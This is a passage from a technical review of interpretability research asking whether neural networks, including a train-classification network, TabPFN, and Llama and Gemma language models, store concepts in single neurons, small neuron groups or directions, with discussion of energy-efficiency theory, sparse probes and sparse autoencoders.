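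Two features of the theory fit the hypothesis well. First, a network needs neurons only for concepts that something later reads out, not for every concept in its input. Second, several neurons can share a concept without using more energy than one neuron would. If four copies replace a neuron, each with half the activation and half the outgoing weight, their combined output is 4 × ½ × ½ = 1 times the original, and their energy is 4 × (½)² = 1 times the original. Saving energy therefore favours neurons that each carry only one concept, even if several of them carry the same one.

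### When mixing saves energy

Real concepts are seldom independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, found the exact condition for linear networks that reconstruct their input. For two uncorrelated factors, mixing saves energy if

b² < b₁² + b₂²

where b is the constant that the mixed neuron needs and b₁ and b₂ are the constants for separate neurons. If both factors can be at their worst values at once, b equals b₁ + b₂ and mixing costs more. If that combination never occurs, b can be smaller. With b₁ = b₂ = 1, mixing pays off once b falls below about 1.41.

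Even correlated factors get separate neurons if all combinations of their extreme values occur. In one test, removing a single data point turned separate neurons into mixed ones. In nonlinear networks too, removing these extreme combinations from the training data mixed the neurons much more than comparable changes that kept them. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) describes a related geometric condition for when an efficient code determines what each neuron responds to. If the condition fails, rotating the neurons can give different responses that are just as good.

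Passenger cars and reinforced cars occur in all four combinations of present and absent, so the theory predicts separate neurons for them. But no train is empty and has a passenger car, so the theory doesn't guarantee separate neurons for "empty train" and "passenger car". A single neuron might respond strongly to passenger cars, less to freight and least to empty trains. Such neurons could help explain why setting "passenger car" to absent made the network reject some empty trains.

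Dorrell and colleagues also show how a neuron can seem to respond to a mixture of concepts when it responds to only one. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron followed one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would think the neurons for the third responded to a mixture of those two. Freight wagons may be a similar case, and scoring neurons for each shape separately would test this.

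It is unclear how far the energy argument applies to the Type A network. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite mention no penalty on activations when describing their 2021 networks. They also recorded activations after batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values around a new centre, so some can be negative.

### Neurons in a model for tables

In large models, researchers can use sparse probes to count the neurons that carry a concept. Each probe uses only a fixed number of neurons, such as one, five or 20. Wes Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes in 2023 to find features of text that small groups of neurons represent. Fixing the number shows how much accuracy each extra neuron adds, which avoids the main problem with the search on the trains.

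*In Search of Grandmother Cells* skips probes and scores neurons directly. It examines TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, on four hospital tasks such as predicting whether an emergency patient will need intensive care. The concepts are diagnosis codes. For each code, the study ranks the model's 2,304 neurons by how much their activations reveal about it. If a neuron is in the top share q of the ranking, then

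surprisal = −ln q

selectivity = surprisal for this code / total surprisal for all codes

A selectivity of 1 would mean that the neuron stood out for one code and no other. On each task, the study picked the pair of neuron and code with the best balance of the two measures. The highest selectivity among these pairs was 0.73, for a neuron that ranked fifth for congenital malformations. The results were statistically significant on two of the four tasks, and the study reports finding no grandmother cells.

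These measures can't show how well a neuron detects a code. The top-ranked neuron gets the maximum surprisal of ln 2,304, or 7.74, even if every neuron is nearly useless for that code. The significance test depends almost entirely on selectivity, because a top rank alone isn't significant after correcting for the number of pairs tested. The study also doesn't compare relevant codes with irrelevant ones. It shows that some neurons favour one diagnosis over others, a much weaker result than de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's for trains.

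### Small groups in language models

Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. The model has about 459,000 neurons of the kind they examined. When they kept the activations of about 200 selected neurons and replaced each of the others with its average, the model still chose the right form almost as well as before. When they replaced those 200 instead, the model lost nearly all of its preference for the right form. The concept "plural subject" therefore needs many neurons, but only about one in 2,300.

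Single neurons can still have large effects. Arora and colleagues asked a version of the model 50 questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Rescaling one neuron changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", for most of the questions. They chose this neuron for its effect on the answer, so the result doesn't show how well the neuron separates text about capitals from other text, or whether other neurons carry the same information.

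In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for groups of neurons without choosing the concepts in advance. They ran ten million texts through the base model, recorded which neurons most influenced each prediction, and grouped neurons that repeatedly appeared together. They then tested each group on new texts. A group passed if removing it changed the prediction, and if keeping it while removing nearly all other neurons in the same layers left the prediction mostly intact.

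One group of six neurons makes the model predict a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues kept only some of these neurons, removed nearly everything else in the six layers, and measured how much the model's predictions changed on 100 texts. The table shows the change as KL divergence, which is 0 if the predicted probabilities stay the same.

| Neurons kept | Average change in predictions |
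|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest and one particular partner | 0.07 |
| The strongest alone | 0.68 |
| The four others, without that pair | 0.65 |
| None | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron alone produces most of the group's effect, but removing only that neuron hardly changes the model. Some groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the change in the model from 0.05 to 7.37.

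Groups of up to 128 neurons passed these tests in at least one layer for 10.3% of new texts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Groups of up to 16 neurons passed for about 6.7%. Most predictions therefore have no known small group of neurons behind them. Some may depend on distributed codes, but the search could also have missed groups, partly because it covered only the last position in each text.

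Shilov and colleagues suggest that a model may reserve neurons for operations that are common and need precise answers, such as closing a bracket. That would be a version of the relevance hypothesis for language. They didn't test this idea, and they note that common operations are also easier for their method to find.

Another approach is to build the preference for simple neurons into training. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained weight-sparse transformers, language models in which most weights are zero. Rotating the neurons would make many of those zero weights nonzero, so this constraint distinguishes individual neurons from combinations of neurons even more than ReLU does. Arora and colleagues cite the work as evidence that such sparsity makes models easier to interpret. But the work can't show whether ordinary training produces concept neurons, because the researchers imposed the sparsity.

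### Testing directions instead of neurons

If a network stores concepts in superposition, the natural unit to test is a direction. The usual tool for finding directions without labels is a sparse autoencoder. It turns a layer's activations x into a longer list of latents f, then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂f + b

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b and c to minimise

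‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term measures the error in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises large latents, which keeps most of them at zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example with three concepts in two neurons, an autoencoder with three latents could learn the directions of A, B and C, so that each concept has its own latent even though neuron 2 mixes B and C.

The rebuilt activations are never exact, and the error can contain information that the network uses. The list of latents also depends on the researcher's choices. A longer list can split one concept into several narrower ones, such as a latent for each freight shape. A general latent can also fail to activate on cases that a narrower one detects, so a freight latent might not activate for any wagon with a hexagon.

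A sparse code can still involve many latents. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses autoencoders with about 100 active latents at a time in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Across the whole model, about 10,700 to 31,100 latents differed between each text and an altered version of it. Arora and colleagues found that, for verb agreement in Llama, sets of neurons were as small as sets of latents and required no extra training.

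The comparison between relevant and non-relevant concepts also works for directions, but only if each direction is tested on pictures that weren't used to find it. The dense part of the Type A network has 10,480 activations, so with only 320 labelled pictures, some direction will normally separate any two groups of them perfectly, even if the labels are random.

The 2021 probes met that condition. The simplest was a single artificial neuron, which reads one direction in the network's activations. These probes generally detected relevant concepts better than non-relevant ones, but probes on other networks also detected many features that the task didn't need, so the difference between relevant and non-relevant concepts is probably weaker for directions than for single neurons.

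Sparse autoencoders further complicate the comparison because they learn to reconstruct activations whether or not later layers use the information. If the Type A network kept a faint trace of open roofs, an autoencoder might have a latent for it. To test whether the network uses that information, an experimenter would have to change the latent and check whether the answer changed. In a language model, nearly every concept is slightly relevant, so an experiment could only compare more useful concepts with less useful ones.

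### One neuron, a small group or a direction

The hypothesis could mean that a relevant concept has one neuron, a small group of interchangeable neurons, or only a direction. Removing the best neuron and repeating the search can tell these apart. If only one neuron carries the concept, the next-best score will be much lower. If a group does, the scores will stay high until the experimenter has removed most of the group. If the concept has only a direction, no neuron will score well, even in the first search.

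For the concepts de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested, the best description is a small group of neurons per concept. The 20 best neurons for reinforced cars average 99% accuracy, so the network would still have accurate ones if it lost the best. The neurons for "an" are similar, although Shilov and colleagues identified them by their effects rather than by how well their activations separate texts. The idea that each concept has a single neuron is therefore wrong for these cases. It may be right for a few others, such as the neuron essential to the copying group.

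Attributing a concept to a small group of neurons also answers part of Freiesleben's objection to single units. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, he defines representation for any part of a model, including combinations of variables, so a group can meet his conditions of coactivation and functional role even if the network can do without any one of its neurons.

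The version with directions covers the most cases but is the hardest to refute, because a probe can find a direction for almost anything the activations preserve. It may be the only version that holds for freight wagons and the Type B concepts. For example, if a probe could identify long trains from the Type B network's activations with 97% accuracy but no single neuron separated them well, a relevant concept would have a direction but no concept neurons.
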